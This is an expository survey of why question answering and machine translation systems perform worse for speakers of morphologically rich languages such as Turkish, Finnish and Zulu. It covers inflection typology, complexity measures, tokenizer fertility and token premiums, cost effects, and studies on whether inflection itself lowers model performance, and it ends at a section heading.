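# Unequal performance of question answering and machine translation for speakers of morphologically rich languages

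## What inflection is and whom the performance gap affects

Inflection is a change in a word's form that marks grammar, such as number, case, tense, person or gender. English has little of it, and a noun like *house* has hardly any forms besides the plural *houses*. In Turkish, which has a great deal, the single word *evlerimizden* means "from our houses". It divides cleanly into *ev* "house", *-ler* for the plural, *-imiz* "our" and *-den* "from". Each of these parts is a morpheme, the smallest part of a word that has a meaning. A language is morphologically rich if it expresses much of its grammar inside words, so that one dictionary word has many forms. Turkish, Finnish, Polish and Swahili are examples.

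Question answering and machine translation systems often work less well in morphologically rich languages than in English. The performance gap is the difference in how well systems do the same task for two languages or two groups of speakers. Inflection is one plausible cause, but these languages also differ from English in script, in how much text a system can learn from, and in how much engineers considered them when designing the systems. In their survey of the research, *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models*, Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the gap to design choices and little of it to any inherent difficulty of the languages.

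### Agglutinative and fusional languages

The classroom exercise *Turkish nouns* lists forms such as *evler* "houses", *evlerimiz* "our houses" and *evden* "from the house", and asks students to work out the order of the parts, which is noun, plural, possessive, case. A student who knows this order can build *evlerimizden* "from our houses", which is not on the list. Software needs the same ability, because no collection of text contains every form of every word.

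Inflection changes a word's form to fit its place in the sentence, without making a new word. *A Word Grammar of Turkish with Morphophonemic Rules* gives the example *evde* "at home", a form of the noun *ev*. Derivation makes a new word, as English makes *teacher* from *teach*. Turkish, which has about 75 million native speakers, can add several endings of both kinds to a word. According to *Resources for Turkish Dependency Parsing* (2020), a verb can have up to eight or nine inflectional categories, and a word can have up to six derivational affixes.

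An agglutinative language tends to add one morpheme for each grammatical feature, while a fusional language tends to combine several features in one ending. Bickel and Nichols's *Exponence of Selected Inflectional Formatives* contrasts Turkish with Russian. The Turkish genitive ending is *-in* and the plural is *-ler*, so the genitive plural is *-ler-in*. The Russian genitive singular ending is *-i* or *-a*, and the genitive plural ending is *-ej*, *-ov* or nothing. No part of these endings means only "genitive" or only "plural".

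These types are matters of degree, and a language can have one of the features that supposedly define a type without having the others. Haspelmath (1999), in *The Agglutination Hypothesis*, scored 25 languages from 0 to 100 on three features of fusional grammar: endings that combine several meanings, stems that change, and different endings for the same meaning. Latin scored 66 and 84 on the two features of endings but only 7 for changing stems. German, usually called fusional, scored 2 for combined meanings, below the textbook agglutinative languages Finnish (13) and Hungarian (18). Haspelmath found at most a very weak tendency for the three features to occur together. The study is a conference handout without significance tests, and it counts person and number as one category, which lowers the scores for combined meanings. Even so, it gives reason to be wary of averages over "the agglutinative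 languages".

Other languages fit the two labels even less well. Bickel and Nichols's *Fusion of Selected Inflectional Formatives* gives the example of Hebrew *šamarti* "I guarded" and *ʔešmor* "I will guard", where the whole pattern of vowels and affixes marks tense. Vietnamese, an isolating language, has practically no inflection. Even Turkish words are not always as easy to analyze as *evlerimizden*. *Parsing Turkish with the Lexical Functional Grammar Formalism* lists four readings of *çocukları*: "his children", "their child", "their children", and "children" as the object of a verb.

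Fusional and agglutinative languages can score almost the same on a graded measure. In *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025) counted how many different tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads, stand next to a given token inside words. In proceedings of the European Parliament, the average was 2.12 for English and 7.14 for Finnish. Lithuanian, usually classed as fusional, averaged 6.26, and Estonian, classed as agglutinative, averaged 6.27.

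### Measuring how rich a language is

The most direct measure is the number of forms per dictionary word. Cotterell, Kirov and colleagues (2018), in *On the Complexity and Typology of Inflectional Morphological Systems*, took these from a large database of inflection tables. An English noun has 2 forms there and a Turkish noun 108; an English verb has 5 and a Turkish verb 120. (The noun and verb headings in their table stand the wrong way round.)

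People use only a fraction of those forms. In *What do complexity measures measure?*, Çöltekin and Rama (2022) counted the average number of forms per dictionary word in 20,000-word samples of real text and found between about 1 and about 2.5, depending on the language. A learner of Turkish, human or machine, therefore encounters most nouns in very few of their possible forms and has to work out the rest.

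The type-token ratio is the number of distinct words in a text divided by the total number of words, so computing it requires no dictionary. "In the house, from the house, houses" has five distinct words out of seven, a ratio of 0.71. The Turkish equivalents, *evde, evden, evler*, are three distinct words out of three, a ratio of 1. Words repeat more in longer texts, so the ratio falls with length. The moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) corrects for this by sliding a window of fixed size through the text and averaging the ratios. *Morphology Matters* (2020) uses a window of 500 words. MATTR is easy to compute and works for almost any language with spaces between words, but it is a rough measure of inflection because a writer's large vocabulary raises it just as a grammar with many endings does.

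Then there is predictability. A language may have a hundred forms per noun that all follow from one rule, or six that a learner must memorise. Cotterell and colleagues measured this as entropy, the average uncertainty about a word's whole set of forms *m*₁ to *m*ₙ:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*m*₁, …, *m*ₙ) log₂ *p*(*m*₁, …, *m*ₙ)

The sum runs over every possible set of forms, and *p* is the probability of each. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so Cotterell and colleagues trained a neural network to predict forms from one another and measured its uncertainty on 50 words it had not seen. They counted only the easiest way to predict each form. For example, German *Händen* "(to) hands" is hard to predict from the singular *Hand* but trivial from the plural *Hände*, so they used the prediction from *Hände*. Across 31 languages for nouns and 23 for verbs, they found that a language could have very many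 forms or very irregular ones, but not both.

Çöltekin and Rama did not find this trade-off. They trained a simpler program to produce the inflected form from the dictionary word and its grammatical features, and its errors rose with the number of forms per word (a correlation of 0.78). Their explanation, which they call unconfirmed, is that real text is full of common words, which are the irregular ones, while in a complete inflection table thousands of regular forms outnumber them. If that is right, the results are compatible, and the result from running text is closer to what a translation system handles.

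These measures agree that Finnish is morphologically richer than English, but the choice of measure can change the ranking of languages in the middle of the range. Çöltekin and Rama report that a single dimension explains 92.62% of the variation in eight of the measures, and *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) uses the same eight for 33 languages. The percentage looks too high, because the correlations that Çöltekin and Rama publish imply that one dimension could explain at most about 62% if all eight measures were on a common scale. The reported figure is probably higher because one measure, the largest number of grammatical features on any dictionary word, runs from 0 to 19 and outweighs the type-token ratio, which cannot exceed 1.

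### What the systems do

A question answering system first cuts the question into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. If the user supplies no text, the system may search a collection for passages that resemble the question. An extractive system then scores every position in the passage as a possible start or end of the answer and returns the highest-scoring stretch word for word. A generative system, such as a chatbot, writes its own answer one token at a time. Inflection matters as early as the search, because the answer to a question about *ev* may be in a sentence that contains only *evlerimizden*.

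A translation system also begins with tokens. It computes numbers for each token that depend on the surrounding words, then writes the translation one token at a time. At each step, it estimates the probability of each token in its vocabulary, given the source sentence and the translation so far, and picks a likely one. To translate "from our houses" as *evlerimizden*, it has to express "from", "our" and the plural *-s* as suffixes on one word, in the right order.

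Researchers judge the underlying language models by perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. It is the inverse of the average probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20. Comparing perplexity across languages can mislead. Poelman and colleagues imagine a Spanish model with a perplexity of 20 on *Sabe jugar al ajedrez*. An English model might score 22 on "Do you know how to play chess" and 18 on "Can you play chess". Both are fair translations, so which language looks harder to predict depends on the translator's wording.

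Two common scores for answers are exact match and token F1. Exact match is 1 if the answer equals the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Token F1 gives credit for shared words by taking the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the system's words that are in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that the system found). Suppose the reference is "in our house" and the system answers "our house". Exact match is 0, precision is 2/2, recall is 2/3, and F1 is 0.8. In Turkish, the reference would be *evimizde* and the answer *evimiz*. The mistake is the same, but F1 is 0 because no whole word matches.

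BLEU and chrF, the usual scores for translation, differ in a similar way. BLEU takes the shares of the output's single words, pairs, triples and quadruples that also occur in a reference translation, calculates their geometric mean, and penalises output that is too short. If the reference is "we came from our houses" and the output is "we came from our house", the shares are 4/5, 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2, and BLEU is about 0.67. The Turkish reference is *evlerimizden geldik*. A system that makes the same error writes *evimizden geldik*, which matches one of the two words and no pair, so it scores 0 unless the software smooths the result. chrF compares sequences of one to six characters and gives recall more weight than precision. All nine letters of *evimizden* and seven of its eight letter pairs occur in *evlerimizden*, so chrF still gives the output most of the credit. A variant, chrF++, also compares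 single words and word pairs.

### Three groups of speakers

The word "inflection" brings to mind speakers of richly inflected languages, who use the standard endings of their language correctly. If inflection makes a system work badly for them, the reason is that their language has so many forms or that the system's designers handled those forms poorly.

Learners and dialect speakers are in a different position because the word endings they use differ from the standard. This happens in every language, including English. Tan, Joty and colleagues (2020), in *It's Morphin' Time!*, point out that more than 700 million people, two-thirds of all English speakers, speak it as a second language, and that many native speakers use a dialect such as African American Vernacular English. They tested systems by inflectional perturbation, which changes the endings of words but keeps the words themselves.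 They used only English input, and an English word usually has fewer than five possible forms.

Inflection may not be a problem for speakers of languages with little digital text. Yoruba, for example, is an isolating language with almost no inflection, but systems have far less text to learn from in Yoruba than in English. Shani and colleagues report that systems generally do better in languages that have more data or resemble the languages most common in the training text. Script can be another disadvantage, because the standard text encoding uses one byte for an English letter and three for a Devanagari character.

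The groups overlap. Polish and Quechua are both richly inflected, but Polish has plenty of text and Quechua has very little. Swahili is also richly inflected, has less text than Polish, and is a second language for most of its speakers, so one user may belong to all three groups. People also change groups when they switch languages. For example, a native Turkish speaker in Berlin might write standard Turkish to a relative and learner's German to the tax office.

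Evidence that the gap affects one group therefore does not show that it affects another. When a system fails on an English question with altered endings, the failure shows how much the system relies on the endings it expects, but not that correct Turkish fares worse than correct English. A low score on standard Turkish does not show how well the system handles a learner's Turkish, and a gap between English and Quechua might come entirely from the lack of Quechua text. To isolate the effect of inflection, a researcher has to hold the data, the script and the system's design constant while the inflection varies, which natural languages rarely allow.

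The question has three parts: who gets worse service, why, and when that is unfair. Knowing who is affected and why does not settle whether the gap is unfair. That also depends on how much harm it does and whether the provider could have closed it at reasonable cost. A gap of ten points may do no harm in a restaurant search but a great deal in an asylum interview. Discrimination law also tests whether a practice that is neutral on its face puts a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification.

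## How tokenizers split inflected words and what the splitting costs

A tokenizer splits text into tokens drawn from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Recent vocabularies have between about 100,000 and 260,000 entries, shared by all the model's languages. A frequent word normally has its own entry, but the tokenizer splits a rare word into smaller pieces, and in a richly inflected language most forms of most words are rare.

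### Byte-pair encoding

Byte-pair encoding is the usual way to build a tokenizer's vocabulary. It began in 1994 as a data compression method, and Sennrich and colleagues applied it to machine translation in 2016. The procedure starts with single characters, merges the two neighbouring tokens that occur together most often in the training text into a new token, and repeats this step until the vocabulary reaches the desired size (Churchill and Skiena, 2026, *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*).

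An invented text of thirteen Turkish words contains *araba* "car" six times, *arabalar* "cars" three times and *kızlar* "girls" four times. The most frequent pair of adjacent letters is *a* + *r*, with 16 occurrences (one in each *araba* and *kızlar*, two in each *arabalar*), so the first new token is *ar*. When pairs tie, the tokenizer merges the one furthest left in the word. To split a new word, it repeats the merges in the same order. The table shows these steps for *arabaları*, "the cars" as the object of a verb, a form that does not occur in the text.

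| Merge | Pair | Occurrences | *arabaları* after the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a + r | 16 | ar / a / b / a / l / ar / ı |
| 2 | ar + a | 9 | ara / b / a / l / ar / ı |
| 3 | ara + b | 9 | arab / a / l / ar / ı |
| 4 | arab + a | 9 | araba / l / ar / ı |
| 5 | l + ar | 7 | araba / lar / ı |

The result splits the word along its morphemes, into "car", the plural ending and the object ending. This is partly luck, since the algorithm has no information about plurals and found *lar* only because two different nouns in the text share it.

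If a beekeeper had instead written the text, and it contained *bal* "honey" twelve times, *arı* "bee" ten times and *araba* six times, the first five merges would produce *ba*, *ar*, *bal*, *arı* and *ara*, and *arabaları* would be split into *ara/bal/arı*. The last two pieces spell "honey" and "bee", and neither the stem nor the plural suffix stays whole. Both splits have three tokens, so a token count does not distinguish them.

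In an example from *Investigating the Effect of Segmentation Methods on Neural Model based Sentiment Analysis* (2019), a tokenizer with a vocabulary of 5,000 splits *bulaşıkları* "the dishes" into *bul/aşı/kları*, although the morphemes are *bulaşık/lar/ı*. A vocabulary of 30,000 keeps the word whole. Researchers disagree about whether splitting words at morpheme boundaries improves a model.

English words tend to stay whole because English dominates the training text, so most merges join English letter pairs. English words also have very few forms, so each form occurs more often. If an English noun with 2 forms and a Turkish noun with 108 each occurred 1,080 times, spread evenly over their forms, each English form would occur 540 times and each Turkish form 10 times. Real text is less even, but many forms are still rare. Raja (2026), in *வேர்ச்சொல் (VerChol)*, counted 1.85 million distinct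 words in the Tamil Wikipedia, and 60.6% of them occur only once, too rarely for any frequency-based method to give them their own tokens.

Script also affects the number of tokens, independently of inflection. According to *Morpheus* (2026), the language model GPT-2 introduced a version of the algorithm that starts from bytes instead of characters, which lets it encode any text. Each letter of the Ethiopic script, used to write Amharic, takes three bytes, as a Devanagari character does. If the vocabulary contains no merges for Ethiopic, every letter becomes three tokens.

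### Fertility and token premium

Fertility is the average number of tokens per word. Altinok (2026), in *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale*, calculates it for *Evlerimizden ayrıldık ve Ankara'ya döndük*, "We left our houses and returned to Ankara". The first word splits into four tokens, *ev/ler/imiz/den*. The whole sentence has 13 tokens and 6 words, counting the full stop as one of each, so its fertility is 2.17. Without the full stop, it is 12/5, or 2.4.

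The token premium is the number of tokens a text needs in one language divided by the number the same content needs in English. People often treat the ratio of two fertilities as if it were the premium, but the two differ whenever the languages use different numbers of words:

premium = (fertility ÷ English fertility) × (words ÷ English words)

Inflected languages often need fewer words because an ending replaces a preposition, pronoun or article. In a hypothetical example, an English text has 1,000 words at 1.2 tokens each, or 1,200 tokens, and its translation has 700 words at 3.0 tokens each, or 2,100 tokens. The translation's fertility (tokens per word) is 2.5 times that of the English text, but its premium (the ratio of total tokens) is 2,100/1,200, or 1.75.

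Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, avoid fertility for this reason and because no definition of "word" works for every language. They cite one word of Eastern Canadian Inuktitut that means "They wanted to catch a walrus".

Two studies from 2026 show how much the choice of measure matters. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) reports a "premium" that is a ratio of fertilities. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) uses a ratio of total token counts for 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The figures below are both for OpenAI's o200k tokenizer.

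| Language | Ratio of fertilities (Somide) | Token premium (Câmara) |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1.18 | 1.32 |
| Swahili | 1.54 | 1.42 |
| Yoruba | 1.85 | 3.14 |
| Kinyarwanda | 1.88 | 1.47 |
| Zulu | 2.26 | 1.62 |
| Amharic | 7.36 | 6.76 |

Richly inflected Zulu has a higher fertility (tokens per word) than Yoruba, which has almost no inflection, but Yoruba uses about twice as many tokens in total. The studies used different texts, so word counts alone don't explain the differences. Câmara's figures for languages with many accents may also be too high. He reports a token premium of 3.56 for Vietnamese, whereas Churchill and Skiena found 1.50 with the same tokenizer on other text, possibly because his source file stores accents as separate characters. For Yoruba, he cites another study's figure of 2.37, which is still well above the ratio of the fertilities.

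### Script and inflection in the 2026 surveys

Ovcharov (2026), in *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, measured fertility, the number of tokens per word, on parallel text in 25 languages. Averaged across the tokenizers of Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 3.3, Gemma 2, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3, fertility was 1.23 for English, 1.46 for Spanish, 1.76 for German, 2.25 for Polish, 2.71 for Hungarian and 2.99 for Finnish. It was highest for Greek (3.09) and Maltese (3.10).

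This order roughly follows the amount of inflection, but with several exceptions. Bulgarian has lost nearly all its noun cases, yet its fertility of 2.33 is slightly above that of Polish, which has seven cases. Ukrainian, which like Bulgarian is written in Cyrillic, has a grammar similar to that of Polish, but its fertility of 2.66 is 18% higher. Ovcharov attributes this difference to data, since one large training collection has three times as much Polish as Ukrainian. Greek's fertility depends mostly on the tokenizer, with 2.29 tokens per word for Llama 4 Maverick and 5.73 for Qwen3.

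Vocabulary size does not explain such differences. Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3 both have vocabularies of about 128,000 tokens, but Llama 3.3 splits the Ukrainian word for "responsibility" into four pieces and DeepSeek V3 splits it into eight. Ovcharov concludes that the differences depend on how many of a vocabulary's merges are for Cyrillic. He also says that efficient tokenizers preserve morphemes, but his own examples only partly support this. Gemma 2 splits the same word into just four pieces (*vid/povi/dal/nist* in Latin letters), but it cuts through the root *povid*.

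Somide's survey covers 19 African languages and 11 tokenizers. Every language had higher fertility (more tokens per word) than English on every tokenizer. The table gives the fertility of some of these languages. Somide treats text written in N'Ko, a West African alphabet, as a separate language.

| Language | GPT-5 (o200k) | Llama 3.1 | Llama 4 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.22 | 1.23 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
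| Hausa | 1.65 | 2.12 | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| Swahili | 1.87 | 2.46 | 2.12 | 2.08 |
| Zulu | 2.75 | 3.53 | 3.16 | 3.18 |
| Amharic | 8.97 | 11.90 | 3.74 | 3.04 |
| N'Ko | 10.87 | 10.87 | 10.87 | 10.73 |

The Amharic results separate the effects of script and inflection fairly well. Amharic's fertility (tokens per word) fell from 11.90 to 3.74 between two generations of Meta's tokenizer. The grammar was the same for both, so most of the excess came from missing Ethiopic tokens. On Gemma 4, whose vocabulary evidently covers the script, Amharic has a slightly lower fertility than Zulu, which uses Latin letters. For N'Ko, nine of the eleven tokenizers gave between 10.86 and 10.87 tokens per word, which suggests that all nine split the text into bytes.

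Somide attributes the higher fertility of Zulu, Xhosa and Shona among Latin-script languages to their dense morphology. Spelling may also contribute. Zulu writes "I love them" as one word, *ngiyabathanda*, while the related language Sesotho writes much the same sequence of morphemes as four, *ke a ba rata*. Sesotho has a fertility of only 1.70 on GPT-5's tokenizer, so some of the apparent effect of inflection in these figures comes from conventions about where to put spaces.

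Measurements of the token premium also suggest that script matters more than inflection. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, counted tokens for translated news on six public tokenizers. Across the tokenizers, the median premium over 124 translations ranged from 1.69 to 2.15. The premium for Basque, which is agglutinative and uses Latin letters, ranged from 1.54 to 1.89. For Khmer, which has almost no inflection but has its own script, it ranged from 2.43 to 14.32.

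A very low token count can mean that the tokenizer lacks a language's script and replaces whole words with a single "unknown" token. This probably explains why Churchill and Skiena found that multilingual BERT, an older model, needed less than half as many tokens for Shan, a language of Myanmar, as for English, though they interpreted the result as efficiency. Câmara saw this failure with one of his tokenizers and excluded the affected figures.

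Unequal amounts of training text do not fully explain the differences in token counts either. Arnett and colleagues trained separate tokenizers for 97 languages, each on 300 megabytes of text and with the same vocabulary sizes. The number of tokens for the same content still varied widely, and adjusting the amount of text for each language's byte premium (how many more bytes than English it needs for the same content) made no difference. The proportion of spaces in a language's text explained about 16% of the variation, because most tokenizers never merge across spaces.

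### Price, delay and context space

Providers charge by the token, so at a fixed price per token, the text in the invented example costs 1.75 times as much as its English original. Models write one token at a time, so a reply of that length also takes about 1.75 times as long to generate. The context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once, also holds less text. A window of 128,000 tokens holds about 107,000 English words at 1.2 tokens each. In the other language it holds about 43,000 words, with the content of 61,000 English ones, or 57% as much. The ratio of fertilities would give 40%, which is too low because the other language uses fewer words for the same content.

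Somide's cost estimates contain this error. He estimates that a service handling a million queries a month, each with 1,000 words of input and a reply of the same length, would cost $183,000 a year in English, $412,000 in Zulu and $1.35 million in Amharic. With Câmara's premiums, Zulu would cost about $296,000 and Amharic about $1.23 million. Ovcharov's statement that Ukrainian costs 2.2 times as much as English is also based on fertilities. Ukrainian has no articles, so it probably needs fewer words than English, which would make the true surcharge smaller.

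The premium compares languages within one tokenizer, so it can't be used to tell which provider is cheaper. Serval found that the tokenizer of Anthropic's Claude 5 models had a French premium of 1.45, lower than Llama 3's 1.58. But the Claude tokenizer split all text into smaller pieces, using 84,000 tokens for an English collection that the other tokenizers encoded in 52,000 to 54,000.

In long conversations, a language's extra cost can be proportionally larger than its extra token count, because many applications resend the whole history with each new message and some providers charge a higher rate for long inputs. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens for inputs up to 200,000 tokens and $4 for longer ones. Serval simulated a conversation that grows by the equivalent of 5,000 English tokens per turn, with French needing 1.41 times as many tokens as English. The French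 version reached the higher rate at turn 29 and the English one at turn 41. Between those points, each French turn cost 2.8 times as much as the English one, and the extra cost of the French conversation to date rose from 41% to 112% before falling again.

Doubling the number of tokens usually about doubles the cost of training a model, rather than quadrupling it as *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) claims. Only the cost of the attention step, which compares each token with the others, grows with the square of the sequence length, and Serval points out that this step is just one part of the computation. Developers also usually cut training text into sequences of a fixed length, so twice as many tokens make more sequences rather than longer ones.

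### The Token Tax study

Lundin and colleagues tested whether languages that cost more to process also get less accurate answers. They gave 11 models multiple-choice questions from AfriMMLU, a professionally translated set in 16 African languages. The questions covered elementary mathematics, global facts, geography, microeconomics and international law. On average, accuracy was 30 percentage points lower in the African languages than in English. The gap was smaller for the two reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. It was 15 points for OpenAI's o1 and 23 for DeepSeek R1, compared with 25 to 40 for the other nine models.

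They then fitted a straight line for each model and subject, predicting accuracy in a language from its fertility. They left out o1, whose tokenizer is not public, so ten models and five subjects gave 50 regressions. All 50 slopes were negative, meaning that accuracy tended to be lower in languages with more tokens per word. At the usual threshold (*p* < 0.05), 24 of the slopes were significant. With 50 tests, two or three would pass that threshold by chance alone, and 12 remained significant after a correction for this. In those 12, each additional token per word was associated with a drop in accuracy of 8 to 18.5 percentage points.

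Fertility explained between zero and 52% of the variance in accuracy across the 50 regressions. It explained at least 24% in the 24 significant regressions and less than 10% in 14 others. For DeepSeek R1 on global facts, there was practically no relationship (*p* = 0.95). The 52% comes from Aya 23 on elementary mathematics, where its average accuracy in the African languages was 25.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. The result for Llama 3.1 405B on microeconomics is more informative, because that model averaged 40.5% and fertility explained 48% of the variance.

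The 50 negative slopes are weaker evidence than 50 independent findings would be, because every regression uses the same languages, and some of these, such as Zulu and Xhosa, are closely related. The sample is also small. The published statistics imply 17 data points per regression, one more than the 16 languages described, and with so few points a single extreme language can change the slope considerably.

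Lundin and colleagues acknowledge that fertility and accuracy could be correlated even if splitting words did no harm. A language with little text on the internet receives few merges, which raises its fertility, and the model also learns less of the language, which lowers its accuracy. Their explanation of the fertilities is also doubtful. They attribute high values to agglutination and place Amharic in the middle of the range, but in Somide's counts Amharic has a higher fertility than both Swahili and Zulu on ten of eleven tokenizers, mainly because of its script. Somide found no correlation between his fertility ratios and GPT-4o's accuracy in 15 languages (*r* = 0.04).

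A provider can use the correlation between fertility and accuracy across languages to choose which languages to test first. The many weak correlations are also evidence against fertility being the main cause of low accuracy in every model and subject. But a correlation cannot show how much accuracy would improve if a developer changed only the tokenizer.

Arnett and colleagues ran into this limit in their work on token counts. Similarity between the tokenizer's training text and the test text was their best single predictor of how many tokens a language needed, and it explained 24% of the variation. But when they retrained tokenizers for seven languages on translations of matched content, to remove differences in subject matter, the differences in token counts hardly shrank. To test fertility in the same way, researchers would have to train one model twice on the same text, with tokenizers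 that split its words differently.

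## Whether rich inflection itself causes lower performance

The correlation between fertility and accuracy in *The Token Tax* does not show whether inflection itself lowers performance. Most research on the question tests language models on text prediction instead of question answering or translation, because text prediction needs no annotated data and can be tested in hundreds of languages.

### The sparsity argument

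The main reason to expect rich inflection to lower performance is sparsity. If a noun has many forms, each form occurs less often in the training text, so a language model has fewer examples to learn it from.

Gerz, Vulić and colleagues (2018) point out in *On the Relation between Linguistic Typology and (Limitations of) Multilingual Language Modeling* that the number of forms grows quickly because the values of each grammatical category combine with those of every other. A noun with two numbers and six cases has 12 forms. If it can also take any of six possessive endings, or none, it has 84.

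Older systems hid this problem by keeping only the most frequent words and replacing the rest with a single "unknown" marker. Gerz and colleagues give a ten-word Finnish sentence about the origin of geometry in Egypt. With a vocabulary of the 10,000 most frequent words, only *jossa sitä* "where it" remains. The replacement also lowers perplexity, which makes the model look better than it is. They cite a Finnish model whose perplexity was about 20 when it had to predict only the 5,000 most frequent words and about 2,000 when it had to predict all of them.

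The sparsity argument is strongest for a system that treats every form as a separate unit. A model that splits *evlerimizden* into *ev/ler/imiz/den* can learn about *-den* from every other noun that takes it. So if sparsity is the cause, the harm should be greatest when the units are whole words and smaller when they are pieces that recur in many words.

### Results from 2018 to 2020

Gerz and colleagues trained three kinds of model on 34,000 Wikipedia sentences in each of 50 languages, and used another 6,000 per language for tuning and testing. The models predicted whole words, and their perplexity correlated strongly with the language's type of morphology. This fits the sparsity argument, but current systems do not predict whole words.

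In *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?*, Cotterell, Mielke and colleagues (2018) tested a model that predicts one character at a time on the same European Parliament speeches in 21 languages. They measured surprisal, which is −log₂ *p* for a sentence to which the model assigns probability *p*, and divided it by the length of the English version to put the languages on one scale. Surprisal was 0.85 bits per English character for English and 1.05 for Finnish. It generally rose with the number of inflectional categories, which they put at 6 for English and 198 for Finnish.

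Cotterell and colleagues then replaced every word with its dictionary form. Finnish dropped to 0.79 bits, below English at 0.83, and the correlation between prediction difficulty and inflection fell from 0.59 to −0.13. They concluded that inflection was the main cause of the differences. But the replacement also removes content, and it removes more from richly inflected languages. English "from our houses" becomes roughly "from our house", while its Turkish equivalent, *evlerimizden*, becomes *ev* "house". A text with less information is easier to predict, however well the model handles endings. The study does not establish whether the endings carry extra information or the models fail to predict endings that are predictable.

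A year later, much the same team could not reproduce the result. Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues (2019), in *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?*, added 106 Bible translations, which brought the total to 69 languages. They separated the content of a sentence from the difficulty of the language with this model:

*y*ᵢⱼ = *n*ᵢ · exp(*d*ⱼ) · exp(*ε*ᵢⱼ)

Here *y*ᵢⱼ is the surprisal of sentence *i* in language *j*, *n*ᵢ is the amount of information in the sentence, *d*ⱼ is the difficulty of the language and *ε*ᵢⱼ is noise. If *d* is 0.1 higher, the model needs about 10.5% more bits for the same content.

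Mielke and colleagues found that the number of inflectional categories no longer predicted difficulty. Finnish had become much easier, probably because the new models were better tuned. German and Hungarian were the hardest languages, and English and Lithuanian were the easiest, although Lithuanian has 152 inflectional categories by the 2018 count. The best predictor across the Bibles was the number of distinct words in the training text, but only for models that used byte-pair tokens. Inflection raises that number, though, and the number of distinct words correlates with the number of inflectional categories at 0.69 in the Parliament data. Mielke and colleagues concede that the 2018 claim may still be true.

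*Morphology Matters* tried to resolve the disagreement using Bibles in 92 languages, including some with extremely rich inflection, such as Central Alaskan Yup'ik. It compared several ways of splitting the same text, one of which was Morfessor, a program that searches statistically for morpheme-like pieces. The table shows its results alongside those of the two earlier studies.

| Study | Languages | Measure of richness | Units | Correlation with difficulty |
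|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotterell and colleagues | 21 | Inflectional categories | Characters | 0.59 |
| Mielke and colleagues | 21 | Inflectional categories | Characters | 0.11 |
| Mielke and colleagues | 21 | Inflectional categories | Byte-pair tokens | 0.09 |
| *Morphology Matters* | 92 | MATTR | Characters | 0.17 |
| *Morphology Matters* | 92 | MATTR | Morfessor pieces | 0.39 |
| *Morphology Matters* | 92 | MATTR | Byte-pair tokens | 0.68 |

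In the largest of these studies, the effect of inflection was strong or weak depending on how the text was split, even though the languages and the text were the same. Hand-written rules for finding morphemes were available for seven languages, including Finnish, Turkish and Cuzco Quechua, and splitting with the help of these rules gave the lowest surprisal in all seven.

This is the best early support for the sparsity argument, but the training text had only about 17,000 verses. A rare token has very few examples in so small a text, so the effect may be weaker in models trained on far more text. The low correlation for characters does not necessarily help speakers of inflected languages, because a method can give nearly equal results across languages by performing poorly in all of them. The character models did worse than the Morfessor models in 80 of the 92 languages.

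### Arnett and Bergen's tests

In *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (2024), Arnett and Bergen first checked whether newer models have the performance gap, then tested three explanations for it. The gap surprised them because children learn regular and transparent systems of endings early.

They compared agglutinative with fusional languages in three sets of results: the perplexities published by Gerz and colleagues, the benchmark scores of five multilingual models, and the perplexities of 1,989 monolingual models in 252 languages. The monolingual models were small, with 4.6 to 29.5 million parameters, and were trained on matched amounts of text, from 1 million to 1 billion tokens. Performance was better for fusional languages in all three.

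For the monolingual models, the type of morphology helped predict perplexity even after accounting for model size and amount of data (*p* < 0.001). It still helped after Arnett and Bergen accounted for language families, but the evidence is weaker. They report χ²(3) = 3.33 and *p* = 0.02, but a chi-squared value of 3.33 would give *p* = 0.34. The figures are consistent if 3.33 is an *F* value, which R normally reports for this kind of regression. The 1,989 models also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because a language could contribute up to 12 models and the regression apparently treated them as independent.

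Their first explanation was morphological alignment, meaning how well the tokenizer's cuts match morpheme boundaries. They created MorphScore to measure it. Each test word has one marked boundary, and the tokenizer scores 1 if it cuts there and 0 if it does not, regardless of any other cuts. Basque *aldiz* consists of *aldi* and *-z*, so *aldi/z* scores 1 and *al/diz* scores 0. A language's MorphScore is the average over its test words, excluding those the tokenizer leaves whole.

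In a sample of 22 languages, agglutinative languages had higher MorphScores than fusional languages, 66.3% against 53.3% (*p* = 0.008). They should have had lower scores if poor alignment caused the gap. MorphScore also had no significant relationship with perplexity, although the published statistics imply that this test covered only 15 languages.

The second explanation was that tokenizers are worse for agglutinative languages. These languages needed 3.5% more tokens for the same content, but token counts did not correlate with perplexity. Arnett and Bergen also measured how evenly each tokenizer uses its vocabulary, using Rényi entropy scaled from 0, when a single token makes up the whole text, to 1, when all tokens are equally frequent. The averages were 0.547 for agglutinative languages and 0.488 for fusional ones. Evenness explained 3% of the variance in perplexity and morphological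 type explained 10%, so at most a small part of the gap could come from evenness. It is also unclear whether higher values are worse, as Arnett and Bergen treat them, or better, as the researchers who proposed the measure for tokenizers do.

Poelman and colleagues later found that the analysis scripts had entered each of these measurements three times, which inflates a *t* value by a factor of about √3. Without the duplicates, the difference in token counts is no longer significant (*t* falls from 2.51 to about 1.45), but the difference in evenness still is (*t* falls from 5.17 to about 2.98).

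### Byte premium

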